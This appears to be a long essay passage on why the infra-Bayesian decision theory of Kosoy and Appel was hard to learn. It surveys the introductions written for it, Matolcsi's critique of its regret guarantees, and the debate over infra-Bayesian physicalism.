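
A line from the third post gives an idea of the climb. To prove that a best policy exists, the originators need beliefs to satisfy several conditions, and one of them is that the following map is continuous:

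π_pa ↦ (pr_{∞,π_pa})⁻¹(Θ(π_pa) ∩ NF ∩ {≤⊙})

A reader has to know all of this to make sense of it:

| Item | Meaning | Where the reader meets it |
|---|---|---|
| A-measure | A scaled probability distribution plus an offset | Second post, Definition 3 |
| NF | The a-measures that give no chance of the Nirvana reward | Third post, Definition 1 |
| π_pa | A plan that may leave some situations undecided | Third post, Definition 4 |
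| Θ | A rule that takes a plan and returns a set of a-measures | Third post, Definition 11 |
| {≤⊙} | The a-measures whose scale and offset add up to no more than a fixed bound | Third post, Definition 13 |
| pr⁻¹ | A way of moving the sets for different plans into one space, so that they can be compared | Third post, Definition 14 |
| Continuity for sets | Plans that first differ only far in the future must give nearby sets, as measured by Hausdorff distance | Just after the line itself |

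The simple idea behind the condition is that the agent's plans for the very distant future should have hardly any effect on what happens now. Suppose a predictor plays Newcomb's game with the agent repeatedly. The condition allows the predictor to fill the box according to what the agent would do in the next hundred rounds. It rules out a predictor who fills the box only if the agent would take one box in every round forever, because then a change in the agent's plan for the millionth round could empty the box now.

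Kosoy and Appel give this explanation themselves, including the example, which supports Shimi's praise for their intuitions. But they give it after the formula and a discussion of why the sets need clipping. They also remark that the condition is more natural than it looks, though a reader who had already given up would miss this.

Only the last row of the table comes from an ordinary mathematics course. The rest is vocabulary defined in the posts themselves. A good background in topology and functional analysis is therefore necessary but far from sufficient, which helps explain why Matolcsi and the mathematically trained commenter struggled too.

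### Prerequisites, order and notation

The advertisement was for someone who could fully understand the mathematics, which draws mainly on four advanced fields. Few people working on AI safety know all four. Shimi didn't know enough measure theory and functional analysis to follow everything, and described switching between twenty Wikipedia pages and still having trouble with the abstractions.

Shimi then found a way to avoid most of the mathematical prerequisites. If there are only finitely many possible outcomes, a measure is a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and an a-measure is the same list with the offset added at the end, so two outcomes give three numbers. Each a-measure gives a value for a payoff, found by multiplying each outcome's number by its payoff and adding the products and the offset. The worst-case value is the smallest of these, and the subject becomes linear algebra.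 Agents that act forever require the more advanced mathematics, but a first explanation doesn't have to begin with them. The prerequisites were therefore partly a result of Kosoy and Appel's choice to prove the general case first, as mathematicians who want theorems usually do.

The order of presentation made the posts harder to read. In the third post, the first result about choosing a policy, a proof that a best one exists, comes after twenty-one numbered definitions and eleven conditions. The theorem on dynamic consistency, the property that motivated the new update rule, comes after twenty-eight definitions, and regret is Definition 30. The second post adds at least eleven more, so a reader who starts at the beginning meets at least thirty-nine definitions before the consistency theorem.

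Some of these definitions are trivial (one is for the plan that decides nothing), and the originators told readers that they could skip the proofs. Even so, readers had to wait a long time to learn why the definitions mattered. A reader of the third post said it was difficult to navigate without a sense of where the definitions were heading. This reader asked what the theory made possible and requested a worked example of an update. As a familiar starting point, the reader proposed a train somewhere on a straight track, with three bell curves for its position and a noisy measurement to update on. The reply correctly explained that the infra-Bayesian update isn't the same as updating every distribution in the set, but it didn't include a worked example.

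The notation was a separate and more avoidable problem. The third post has a reference list of thirty-one entries, in addition to the notation from the second post, and the originators admitted that much of the list wouldn't make sense yet. Some symbols also change meaning. In the second post, h is the function that takes each payoff to its worst-case value. In the third, h is a finite history of actions and observations until the final proof sketch, where it is a function of payoffs again. The letter R stands for regret when written on the line and for rescaling when written as a superscript. This wouldn't stop an expert for long, but a reader who is still unsure what an infradistribution is will find it hard to tell whether a strange formula contains a new idea or an old one in different notation.

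The later posts didn't make the theory easier to follow. In December 2020 Vanessa and Diffractor published *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, which they introduced as a miscellaneous grab-bag of results and which required reading the second post first. A later post made the December post's section on topology obsolete, so anyone who came back after a year away had to work out which parts still held.

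The originators eventually agreed with much of the criticism. In a notice now at the top of the opening post, Diffractor and Vanessa say they no longer recommend the sequence as an introduction, because its notation is obsolete and they didn't write it to teach. They add that it contains some results not covered anywhere else. The notice is undated, but they recommend Gelb's series in it, so it must date from 2025 or later. By then, the posts had been the main route into the theory for about five years.

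Appel had conceded part of the point earlier, in a comment under the same post. Appel reported finding crisper ways of seeing the material all the time, and thought many of the later posts could be explained better from scratch. Appel's example was the Nirvana trick, which by then followed directly from the mathematics. This also explains the dense writing, because in 2020 the originators were describing a theory they had only just found, and its simplest version didn't exist yet.

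### The missing short paper

One commenter on the advertisement wanted a clean, self-contained article of five to fifteen pages that conveyed the main insight, even if it was less general and partly informal. The available material was either very informal, like the interview and a newsletter summary, or the full sequence, in which a reader had to get through a lot before reaching the interesting parts.

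The commenter held up the paper on logical induction as an example to follow. It too has technical parts that the commenter had never understood or had since forgotten, but readers can get the main idea from a short version or a talk. Infra-Bayesianism had neither in 2022. The reader who couldn't say what an inframeasure was had looked for a textbook or a recorded lecture, and a video search found nothing. The reader realised only then that the sequence was original research being explained for roughly the first time.

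A short paper could also have shown specialists how the theory related to work they knew. In the same thread, one of the originators explained that the update rule was equivalent to one that Gilboa and Schmeidler had published in 1993 in the literature on imprecise probability. The main novelty was combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory. A decision theorist who knew the 1993 paper could have recognised the update at once, but could not have seen the connection from terms like "infradistribution" and "sa-measure".

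It isn't clear that anyone could have written such a paper in 2022, though. The same originator doubted that the update rule was as important as good learning algorithms, on which work had only recently begun. The originator also didn't know which kind of infradistribution the theory would end up needing. One kind seemed best suited to physicalism, and a much narrower kind to the early results on learning. An author would have had to guess which version would last. A short paper on credal sets alone would have been safer, and would probably have been enough for most readers.

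### Would easier writing have produced users?

The posts were clearly hard to read, partly for reasons the originators could have fixed. But it doesn't follow that this difficulty explains the low uptake.

Nearly all of the reports come from people who tried the posts and commented, several of them under an advertisement where they had just read that there was a communication problem. Nobody counted the readers who had no trouble, or those who understood the opening post and moved on to something else. The commenter who wanted a short article hadn't read any of the technical parts. This suggests the sequence's reputation put people off before they started, but such a reader can't tell us whether the mathematics would have been useful.

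Demski is the clearest case of a reader who had a use for the theory in mind but stopped because of the difficulty. Clearer prose might not have been enough even for him. People become fluent in mathematics mostly by doing problems, and Appel has said that working through exercises is a much better way to learn the theory than slogging through the old posts.

The comparison with logical induction also supports this view less than it first appears to. The short version gave the commenter the main idea, but the commenter didn't report doing anything with it. With a similar paper on infra-Bayesianism, more people would surely have known what the theory was, but it is unclear how many of them would have gone on to prove something with it or build on it.

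The commenter with the mathematical background also said that, to someone who didn't already know what infra-Bayesianism was about, it wasn't clear that learning it was worth the time. The commenter suggested that the pay for the job might matter. The writing could be to blame for this doubt too, because readers can't judge how useful a theory is if the writing doesn't show them its uses, but the doubt would also fit a theory that isn't very useful.

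The density may even have attracted some people. Matolcsi met others with training in pure mathematics who had become worried about AI and taken up infra-Bayesianism because it was the most mathematical proposal around. Matolcsi had done much the same, and at first assumed that the formulas solved most of the problems described at the top of each post, but no longer thought so after months of study. A clearer account might have let Matolcsi reach that conclusion in a week, but it would not have gained the theory a user.

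These reports are a weaker test of this view than what happened once easier explanations existed. Demski's advertisement led to a hire, and other people were already writing their own introductions. If dense writing was the main obstacle, some readers of those introductions should have gone on to use the theory.

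## What the attempts to explain it achieved

At least eleven explanations of infra-Bayesianism for newcomers appeared between 2021 and 2025. Some readers who had given up on the original posts learned something from the explanations. Very few seem to have gone on to use the theory, though, and most of those who did also had help from its originators.

The table lists the explanations in order, with points and comment counts from LessWrong's index. The points come from readers' votes.

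| Date | Explanation | By | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Long guide to the sequence | Adam Shimi | 61 | 0 |
| March 2021 | Podcast interview | Filan and Kosoy | 35 | 12 |
| May 2022 | Post using school mathematics | Jan Kirchner | 41 | 3 |
| May 2022 | Post on decision theory | Thomas Larsen | 42 | 9 |
| September 2022 | Exercises | Appel, Jack Parker and Connall Garrod | 62 | 10 |
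| September 2022 | Video series | Parker and Garrod | 140 | 6 |
| April 2023 | Non-technical post | Matolcsi | 66 | 14 |
| August 2023 | *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, a PDF | Lorxus | 29 | 22 |
| September 2023 | School-level companion to the PDF | CarolusRenniusVitellius | 16 | 0 |
| October 2024 | Recorded lectures | Kosoy | 78 | 0 |
| May to December 2025 | Five-part series | Gelb | 16 to 57 per part | 13 in all |

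The videos have more points than the founding post, which has 111, so many people wanted an easier introduction. But points only measure approval, and people can approve of a video series without watching it.

### The interview and two short posts

Soon after Filan's interview with Kosoy on AXRP (2021), Rohin Shah, who summarised alignment research in a newsletter, wrote about the sequence and credited the interview with finally helping him understand it well enough to do so. Shah's summary also has one of the simplest explanations of the offset. Suppose a belief set contains two distributions, A and B, and the agent sees something that had a probability of 50% under A and only 1% under B. Scaling each distribution by its probability for that observation makes B's value tiny. A worst-case reasoner looks for the lowest value, so B would dominate the decision because it had predicted badly,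 when it should matter less. The offset prevents this by crediting B with the value expected under B in the other 99% of cases.

Shah still didn't claim to understand the theory very well, and wondered whether best-case reasoning would do just as well. Kosoy replied that the theory's performance guarantees depend on worst-case reasoning, and that best-case reasoning offers no comparable guarantees.

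Later that month some LessWrong readers listened to the interview together and wrote down what still confused them. One understood the example of the half-predictable sequence but not why the sets were convex, or why an update should include value from events that hadn't happened. They also got two different answers about the example. One person thought a standard Bayesian prior that favours simple hypotheses could probably learn that every second bit is 0, though it would fail on more general patterns. Another said nobody should count on it. Filan joined in and admitted not understanding the learning theory during the interview and being too afraid to ask.

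Jan Kirchner's May 2022 post explains the theory with pictures and school mathematics. In its example, someone is looking for a phone in a dark room. Two bell curves describe where the phone might be, and a blinking light serves as evidence. Kirchner runs the update twice, first giving no value to the outcomes the evidence counts against, then full value. The first run looks like Bayes' rule applied to each curve. In the second, the curve that predicted the light badly rises sharply, which Kirchner reads as caution about rare disasters.

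This picture is misleading. The offset is what grows in the second run, and a larger offset makes a distribution less likely to be the worst case. So the distribution that predicted badly has less influence on what the agent does, even though its curve has grown. One reader came away more confused and couldn't see how the value of the other outcomes related to anything else in the post. Kirchner agreed that this was unclear, and had read the originators' reasons for including that value at least twice without understanding them.

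Thomas Larsen's post, from the same month, starts from Newcomb's problem and leaves out most of the framework. A reader asked which possible worlds belong in the agent's set, since an agent that considers all of them would act as if it lived in the worst world imaginable. Larsen explained that Newcomb's problem has one world for each policy the predictor might expect. But Larsen also thought that the sets in general contain almost all probability distributions, which makes the reader's worry worse, because no policy can guarantee much against such a set. A hypothesis such as "every second bit is 0" is useful because it rules out nearly all distributions.

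Another reader asked how the theory differed from evidential decision theory with wrong predictions ruled out. Larsen replied that the two agree in Newcomb's problem but differ in counterfactual mugging, where only the infra-Bayesian agent pays. This is correct, but a reader who has seen only Newcomb's problem cannot know it.

### Exercises, videos and a hire

*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022), published in September 2022, is a set of problems for people who wanted to write their own proofs about the theory. Appel drafted it, and Parker, Garrod and Larsen then added definitions and proof sketches as part of a project with SERI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Others tested it, most prominently Viktoria Malyasova.

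The sheet builds up to the theorem that connects the two descriptions of a belief, as a set of a-measures and as a function that gives worst-case values. In the simplest case, the function is a curve on a graph. If the curve never falls, never has a slope greater than 1, never bends upward, and has a height of zero or more at x = 0, then by the theorem it is the lower edge of a collection of straight lines. For example, the lower edge of the lines y = x and y = 0.2 + 0.5x follows the first line until x = 0.4 and the second after that. Each line is an a-measure, with its slope as the scale and its height at x = 0 as the offset, so the lowest line at each point gives the worst-case value.

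One reader posted solutions through to the end of *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, skipping some parts that looked repetitive, and was pleased to find worst-case reasoning there. Another posted a neater proof of one result. So people with enough mathematics could learn this part of the theory from problems. A third reader warned that people with no training in proofs might get stuck, or think they had proved something when they hadn't.

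The theorem is important but, as Appel admitted, rather distant from most of the later work. Appel promised more sheets and had been writing a textbook, to be updated as the theory changed, but LessWrong's index contains neither.

Parker and Garrod released their videos three weeks later, having made them on a SERI summer fellowship with Appel as their mentor. The first four videos cover background that some viewers could skip. Kosoy checked the next four for accuracy. The series also covers one of Kosoy's proposals for aligning an AI system. The proposal was changing so fast that Parker and Garrod expected part of their explanation to be out of date before most people saw it. Most of the comments were thanks.

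The two reported spending about 400 hours between them learning the theory and another 320 making the videos. The 400 hours are a useful measure of how hard the theory was to learn in 2022, even with one of its originators available to answer questions.

Abram Demski's advertisement from that March also led to a hire. Someone later asked in the comments whether it had resulted in a person being hired who then produced something, and the full reply was "Yes". The person hired may have been Brittany Gelb, but this is only a guess, based on Parker and Garrod thanking Gelb in September 2022 and Gelb later writing the longest course on the theory.

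The copy of the advertisement that Rogers sent to category theorists seems to have achieved less. Rogers hoped that their experience with abstract structure might help them find flaws in the theory's abstractions, but the forum's archive has no replies. By May 2023, the nLab, a wiki popular with category theorists, had an entry defining infra-Bayesianism in a few sentences, but there is no sign that Rogers's message led to it.

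### The game-theory bounty

One commenter on the advertisement had suggested splitting the job into smaller pieces, and thought that a few hundred-hour tasks might need $50,000 to $100,000. In March 2023 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, announced a much smaller bounty, *$500 Bounty/Contest*, for an explanation in the language of game theory, and other readers added $980.

Wentworth suspected that infra-Bayesianism was an ordinary game between an agent and an adversary, described in needlessly abstract language. On this reading, "maximin" means that the agent chooses a strategy and the adversary chooses the reply that is worst for the agent, and the sets are convex because the adversary can randomise between any two replies. Someone who had looked closely at infra-Bayesianism had told one contributor to the prize that the theory might not be very insightful. The contributor left the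 money in but expected to be disappointed.

According to another commenter, Kosoy agreed that the game-theoretic reading basically works. It needs some care, though. Suppose the agent must name black or yellow before someone draws from the urn of 90 balls, and wins 1 if it is right. Naming either colour guarantees nothing, but choosing by tossing a coin that Murphy can't predict guarantees a third on average, as does splitting a bet between the two colours. A Bayesian who expects thirty black balls and thirty yellow ones values black, yellow and the coin toss equally, at a third, and so might choose any of them. The infra-Bayesian agent acts like a Bayesian who always breaks such ties by choosing the option with the highest guarantee.

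Nobody submitted quite what Wentworth had asked for. *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra bayes* (2023) reports that David Matolcsi received three quarters of the pool, or $1,110, for a post with no mathematics. Wentworth called it the best conceptual explanation so far and felt able to say roughly what the theory does and doesn't do. It mainly lacked a connection between the ideas and the formulas.

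Matolcsi describes Murphy as a malevolent deity who can read the agent's mind but must obey some law, which the agent has to discover. This makes it possible to explain the guarantee without equations and to see a limit that is easy to miss. Suppose every fourth bit of a sequence is 0 and the agent has this law on its list of possible laws. The agent only has to get about as many bits right, over the whole sequence, as an agent that knew the law could be sure of getting. It might therefore guess some of the fourth bits wrong and make up for them by guessing other bits correctly. Matolcsi found this only moderately satisfying. Kosoy was happy with it, because a wrong guess might make other bits easier to predict, and what matters is the total score.

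A reading group that discussed the post asked whether someone could trick an infra-Bayesian agent into a series of bets certain to lose money. Matolcsi was fairly sure nobody could, since the agent plans ahead and can refuse both sides of a bet. The group also complained that the post didn't explain convexity, although one of its paragraphs does.

Simple explanations may also have made the theory sound more finished than it was. Some young researchers once messaged Matolcsi to ask whether it was feasible yet to combine competing scientific theories into a single infra-Bayesian model.

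### The PDF and a question about minimums

Lorxus posted *Untangling Infrabayesianism* in August 2023, too late for the bounty. It is 28 pages long and introduces new notation, with a dictionary for translating it back into the old notation. Readers need some topology, linear algebra and measure theory. Much of the discussion under the post was about measure theory, including an example that Lorxus had to correct.

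One commenter couldn't follow the PDF or the original posts, and asked whether all the heavy mathematics was necessary. The commenter wondered whether the agent just keeps a convex set of distributions, discards any that the evidence rules out, and picks the action with the best worst case under the rest, but suspected that this was wrong and couldn't tell what was missing.

The summary is quite good, but it fails in the urn example. Every possible urn could have produced a ball that wasn't yellow, so an agent that only discards impossible distributions learns nothing from hearing "not yellow", however improbable that was under some of them. If the agent instead applied Bayes' rule to each distribution, it would abandon its plan to say "black", which is why the theory adds the scale and the offset. The summary also leaves out the ordinary prior over partial hypotheses, which lets the agent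 learn which ones to rely on.

None of this requires measure theory. Another commenter wrote a short plain-English summary of the motivation, which Lorxus called approximately correct. The commenter also suggested that a one-page introduction would interest more people than a long technical paper.

*An elementary introduction to Infra-Bayesianism*, a school-level companion with simple exercises, followed in September 2023. CarolusRenniusVitellius posted it with incomplete answers, preferring that to never posting it.

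### The series the originators recommend

Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is the most complete introduction. Kosoy and Appel discussed the material with Gelb, and at least two other people commented on a draft. The first three parts cover the basics, and the fourth covers Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent's state and action determine the probabilities of its next state. Gelb replaces those probabilities with credal sets. An agent can then use a coarse description of its situation (a robot might track only which room it is in) and still have guarantees about its performance. Gelb also gives a way to compute the best policy when the number of steps is finite, and reports the known bounds on regret.

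Physicalism and infra-Bayesian logic are not in the series, so someone who finishes it still has to go to the originators' posts for those.

Readers who commented on Gelb's posts raised different points from the readers of 2022. One pointed out that Gelb had attributed a measure of distance between distributions to the wrong norm. Another, who had been discussing the definition of regret with a colleague, asked why an agent with no probabilities inside its hypotheses should have probabilities over them. The reply was that this prior is optional, since the originators' papers give a separate bound on the regret under each hypothesis. A prior is a convenient way to demand less of the agent on complicated hypotheses, which take longer to learn.

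Vinayak Pathak had expected credal sets to play a different role, and suggested keeping the classical definition of regret in each environment and using a credal set to represent the learner's uncertainty about which environment is real. Classical worst-case regret and Bayesian regret would then both be special cases. The reply was that this does not address non-realizability.

In the half-predictable sequence, for example, classical regret still compares the learner with someone who knows every patternless bit in advance, which no learner can match. Pathak's mistake was sophisticated, and a well-placed paragraph might have prevented it.

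Readers had moved from asking what the theory was to arguing about its definitions, which looks like progress. But the later readers may have been better prepared, since someone who notices the wrong norm has probably studied the subject before.

### Readers who became contributors

Pathak is the person most likely to have become a researcher because of an explanation. In a comment under Gelb's first post, Pathak objected that a learner can tell two intractable functions on graphs apart by asking about a single easy graph. Pathak argued more broadly that the difficulty of learning should depend on the whole class of hypotheses rather than on how hard each one is to compute. Pathak and Kosoy later wrote the October 2026 paper on robust bandits.

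The comments came before the paper, but they may not have come before Pathak's job at CORAL, because they are undated and the paper is the earliest firm evidence that Pathak worked there. Pathak's interest probably began before Gelb's series. Pathak asked to see the list of projects for Kosoy's mentorship programme before deciding whether to apply, probably while applications were open. Kosoy had announced the programme in February 2025, more than two months before Gelb's first post. Pathak was already a learning theorist who had written several papers on empirical risk minimisation, the standard method of choosing whichever predictor makes the fewest errors on the training data. Gelb's posts may still have helped Pathak see what Kosoy was doing.

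After testing the exercises, Malyasova joined Kosoy's stream of a MATS winter school and there wrote *Fixed points in mortal population games* (2023), a research plan with proofs of statements that Kosoy had made in a comment. But Malyasova had posted an explanation of a theorem about Bayesian learners in April 2022, months before the exercises came out. While on a MATS scholarship, Hannagabor expanded one of Kosoy's drafts into *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024). It describes a learning algorithm that might lead agents who play a game repeatedly to outcomes where none could do better without making another worse off.

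Lorxus worked more independently and submitted an entry for the ALTER prize in September 2023, about two months after posting the PDF. People may learn a theory better by writing an explanation than by reading one, but Kirchner and Larsen also wrote explanations, and neither has a later solo post in LessWrong's index.

Aryal and colleagues built a working agent in 2026 and cited Gelb's series, which is the clearest use of the series by outsiders. This is one project, but it appeared only five months after the final part.

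Kosoy recorded the talks in *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* (2024) for MATS scholars and gives them the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* for self-study. The scholars also get a stipend, a research question and a mentor who answers their emails, so if one of them proves a theorem, it is hard to tell how much the explanations contributed.

It is also hard to tell how much the writing mattered, because there is no theory of similar difficulty and promise that had a clear introduction from the beginning to compare it with. The small number of new users is equally consistent with few people needing the theory and with most potential users giving up on it in 2020. Someone who gave up on the original posts and moved to another field was unlikely to come back five years later just because Gelb had written a better introduction.

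## The view that the theory gave outsiders too little reason to learn it

Some people didn't study infra-Bayesianism because they doubted that it would be worth the effort. When Filan interviewed Kosoy again in 2022, Filan thought many people were putting off reading the posts, partly because of the mathematics and partly because they weren't sure what they would learn. Filan asked Kosoy to persuade them. Kosoy answered that non-realizability makes it hard to think about predictors, groups of agents that try to predict one another, and agents that modify themselves or build something smarter. These are good reasons to want such a theory, but they aren't results that a reader could use.

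If learning the theory offered too little reward, clearer writing would only have helped people decide sooner to work on something else. The best evidence for this view comes from David Matolcsi, who didn't face most of the obstacles that stopped other readers. Matolcsi had the mathematical training, spent three months on the theory, and could ask Kosoy questions throughout, but still published a mostly critical review in February 2023. Matolcsi's main advice to newcomers was to choose a problem and try to build their own framework before looking at infra-Bayesianism.

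Matolcsi compared the theory with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the actions with the best expected result. Kosoy and Appel developed their theory partly to repair AIXI's well-known defects. Matolcsi found many definitions and some conjectures, but very few proven properties of infra-Bayesian agents that AIXI lacked. The table gives Matolcsi's verdicts as of early 2023. The last three rows concern infra-Bayesian physicalism.

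| Problem with AIXI | What infra-Bayesianism offered |
|---|---|
| Nobody can compute its prior, and it learns extremely slowly | Nothing yet |
| It has no sensible way to handle irreversible mistakes | Nothing yet |
| The true environment may be missing from its list | An improvement of unclear size |
| It does badly when others predict its behaviour | A good solution, with minor exceptions |
| It judges simplicity from its own point of view | A promising attempt, without proofs |
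| It may become convinced that it lives in a simulation | A defence against one argument for this |
| Its goals may lose their meaning when it learns new physics | A solution, for those who accept that only computations have value |

Matolcsi didn't blame Kosoy for the gaps. He thought the output was impressive for two people who had worked on hard problems for a few years. But a newcomer had little besides Kosoy's hunch to suggest that this was the right approach, and Matolcsi thought Kosoy would agree that strong evidence was still missing.

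Matolcsi also doubted that even a finished theory would help with AI safety. The case for studying ideal agents is that real ones approximate them. A perfect chess player would never fall for the scholar's mate, a four-move checkmate, so one can predict that Garry Kasparov won't either, without knowing anything about his brain. Matolcsi's counterexample was Napoleon. He had goals and sometimes changed his mind in light of evidence, but a better theory of ideal agents would hardly have helped the British generals predict what he would do. Matolcsi expected the first dangerous AI systems to be about as far from the ideal as Napoleon was. Kosoy hopes that people will either build AI on principles they understand or come to understand deep learning well enough to see which ideal it approximates. Matolcsi was sceptical of both. This objection applies to much of the learning-theoretic agenda, and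 proving theorems about credal sets could not answer it.

### What the guarantees add

In a companion post, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi set out what can be proved in each theory. The post uses two classical theorems as the standard. The first is that a learner can achieve low regret on any class of bandit problems, in which the result of each choice depends only on that choice. The second covers worlds with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

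Both theorems have infra-Bayesian versions, with credal sets in place of single distributions. The version for worlds with hidden states requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. For bandits, the same simple strategy works in both theories. The agent usually picks the option with the lowest average loss so far, and tries the others less and less often. Murphy can make a good option look bad for a while, but can't keep the option's average loss above the worst that the true hypothesis allows. The agent switches if its current choice does worse than that.

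So the learner needn't be any cleverer. What changes is how much a low regret implies about worlds that aren't on the agent's list.

Matolcsi illustrated this with an agent that has a good action and a bad one, where the bad one always loses 1 more. The agent plays the bad action as long as its observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the good action once they don't. A classical bandit learner can follow this stupid policy and still satisfy its guarantee. If the observations were fair coin flips, for example, the pattern would break after two rounds on average, so the policy would lose almost nothing over a long life. But if the observations always alternate, the agent plays the bad action for ever.

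Adding the alternating pattern to the list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because the policy could instead fail on a sequence that shows 1 at the square-free numbers (those not divisible by any square above 1, such as 5 and 6 but not 4 or 18) and 0 elsewhere. No world with finitely many states produces this sequence, so a classical learner whose list contains only such worlds may still fail on it.

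An infra-Bayesian agent can do better here with a rough description. Suppose that every observation of 1 adds 3 to the agent's loss, on top of the loss from its actions, and that one of its partial hypotheses is that every fourth bit and every ninth bit is 0. Murphy may choose the rest. If Murphy shows 1 wherever the hypothesis allows, two thirds of the bits are 1s, and the agent loses an average of 2 a round. About 61% of numbers are square-free, so the 1s in the square-free sequence add only 1.82 a round, but the sequence also triggers the bad action, which brings the total to 2.82. Murphy would therefore choose the square-free sequence, and an agent that took the bad action would have high regret under this hypothesis, so an agent with low regret can't fail in this way.

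The hypothesis has to be reasonably close to the truth for this to work. If the agent's only hypothesis were that anything can happen, Murphy would show 1 every time, for a loss of 3 a round. Murphy would have no reason to use the square-free sequence, and the agent could keep its stupid policy with no regret.

Matolcsi concluded that the guarantees were pretty weak, though better than the classical ones. They depend on a list of partial hypotheses that is short enough for the agent to use and detailed enough to come close to describing any world it might meet. Matolcsi didn't know how detailed the list would have to be, and doubted that this kind of theory could settle which lists are realistic.

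The theory's standard example supports it less than it seems to. Kosoy told Filan that if the odd bits of a sequence behave in a way that a Bayesian's prior doesn't cover, the Bayesian may fail to learn even a simple rule about the even bits. This is true of Bayesians in general, but Matolcsi pointed out that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had proved in 2011 that a predictor with AIXI's kind of prior does learn that every even bit is the same, whatever the odd bits do. That prior can't be computed, and the theorem covers only prediction. Matolcsi didn't know whether an agent that also acts would do as well. Still, someone who already accepted AIXI as an ideal could reasonably say that the example gave them no reason to abandon it.

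Infra-Bayesian agents can still fail in some of the ways Bayesian agents do. Matolcsi imagined an agent whose observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of rewards if the agent plays the costly action until some later round. The reward never comes, and the agent gets a new message with an apology and a bigger promise. With a suitably strange prior, the best policy for a Bayesian agent is to keep falling for this for a large part of its life. An infra-Bayesian agent can fall for it too. It reasons that if Murphy were free to choose the bits, he would choose the most harmful ones, so some law must require the messages and their promises. A prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent this in either theory.

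Both theories handle traps, or irreversible mistakes, even worse. An ordinary environment is a partial hypothesis whose set has a single member, so any class of environments too dangerous for a classical learner to explore is also too dangerous for an infra-Bayesian one. Depending on its prior, AIXI may repeat one safe action its whole life because it suspects that everything else is fatal, or it may experiment confidently and soon kill itself. Matolcsi considered this AIXI's most serious shortcoming as a model of a real agent. Kosoy had some ideas about traps but hadn't developed them, and infra-Bayesianism was never meant to solve this problem.

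### The argument about the hot stove

Kosoy and Matolcsi argued under the companion post about what low regret should mean in ordinary life. People can learn not to touch a hot stove without understanding the rest of the universe, and partial hypotheses are meant to capture this kind of knowledge. Matolcsi objected that the low-regret guarantee concerns only the total loss. Suppose the agent knows that the stove burns, and then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. If none of its hypotheses explains this good luck, the agent is doing better than the guarantee requires, so it could touch the stove again without breaking the guarantee.

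One possible repair is to add hypotheses that limit bad luck, such as "the stove burns, and everything else does at most a certain amount of harm on average". But this requires a period to average over. If the period is fixed, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will refute every such hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, the hypotheses have to specify how long that life is, and some of them become impossible to test without a lot of harm. For example, you would have to touch a stove for half your life to find out whether it burns for that half and then turns things to gold.

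Kosoy replied that touching the stove could be exploration. Early chemists probably looked foolish too, and their experiments led to fertilizers and medicines. Kosoy also thought it natural to assume that a rich but manageable list of hypotheses exists, because a version of AIXI's prior with limits on computing time almost qualifies, and deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well in many areas. Kosoy added that an agent with access to a computer could consider many more hypotheses by writing them as programs, without working each one out in full.

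Matolcsi wasn't persuaded by the argument about exploration, because this agent had already finished exploring the stove. He thought a change in the weather shouldn't remove the guarantee that the agent will leave the stove alone.

Kosoy agreed that low regret alone doesn't rule out touching the stove, but expected that natural learning algorithms wouldn't do so without some plausible hypothesis in its favour. Kosoy then proposed a stricter requirement, that the agent should converge to a policy that remains the best when a little random noise is added to the world, but soon withdrew it. Suppose the agent knows only that one observation and one action are harmless, while the other observation carries a penalty of 1 and the other action a penalty of 0.1. The policy "take the harmless action, unless you have just seen the harmless observation" looks wasteful, but it is sensible if the penalized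 action is what makes the harmless observation appear. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough list of hypotheses may have to touch the stove now and then, because it can never be certain that touching it does no good.

This seems to be a weakness of the guarantee more than of the agents themselves. Matolcsi never showed that a sensible infra-Bayesian algorithm would burn its hand. But the theory's main appeal is what one can prove with it, and here nobody could prove that the agent would behave sensibly.

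### Physicalism and the monotonicity principle

Matolcsi found the questions behind infra-Bayesian physicalism more interesting, but had stronger objections to the answers. Kosoy and Appel developed physicalism because agents like AIXI describe the world only through their own observations. The laws of physics don't specify what an agent's camera will show, so such an agent also needs "bridge rules" that translate facts about particles into pixels. These rules can be more complicated than the laws themselves.

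This leads to strange beliefs. If someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, all its pixels go black. For the agent, this is a very simple event, so the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever the pixels go black is hardly more complicated than ordinary physics. A physicist would dismiss that hypothesis at once, because nothing in physics makes that camera special.

A physicalist hypothesis describes the whole universe from outside, together with the outputs of computer programs. The agent knows its own source code, so it can look for places where the universe is running that code and ask what inputs the code receives there. To do this, it uses the bridge transform to determine which programs the universe is running.

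The transform compares how the universe would look if a program gave one output with how it would look if the program gave another. Suppose a lamp is always either red or green, and the probability of red is 90% if the program outputs 0 and 30% if it outputs 1. The two cases share a 30% chance of red and a 10% chance of green, an overlap of 40%, so the agent concludes that the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 60%. If the lamp behaved the same way in both cases, this minimum would be zero.

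The agent's goals also concern programs. It may value a universe that runs the computations of a happy person, whether in a brain or in a computer. This resolves an old worry that an agent that cares about people might not know what to value once it learns that they are made of atoms. The number of copies doesn't matter either. Kosoy argued to Filan that there is no clear point at which one computation becomes two. Two servers in different rooms seem to run two copies, but it is much less clear how many copies run on one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors.

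The bridge transform gives only a minimum probability that a program is running. The agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the universe might reveal the program running at a smaller scale. In the lamp example, the probability could be anything from 60% to 100%.

The agent plans for the worst case. If it gains 1 when the program runs, Murphy picks the minimum probability, 60%, so the program is worth 0.6. An action that raises the minimum to 90% is worth an extra 0.3. But if the program is a person in agony, and the agent loses 1 when it runs, Murphy picks 100% and the expected loss is 1. Lowering the minimum from 60% to zero doesn't change that loss, because Murphy still picks 100%, so the agent has no reason to prevent the suffering.

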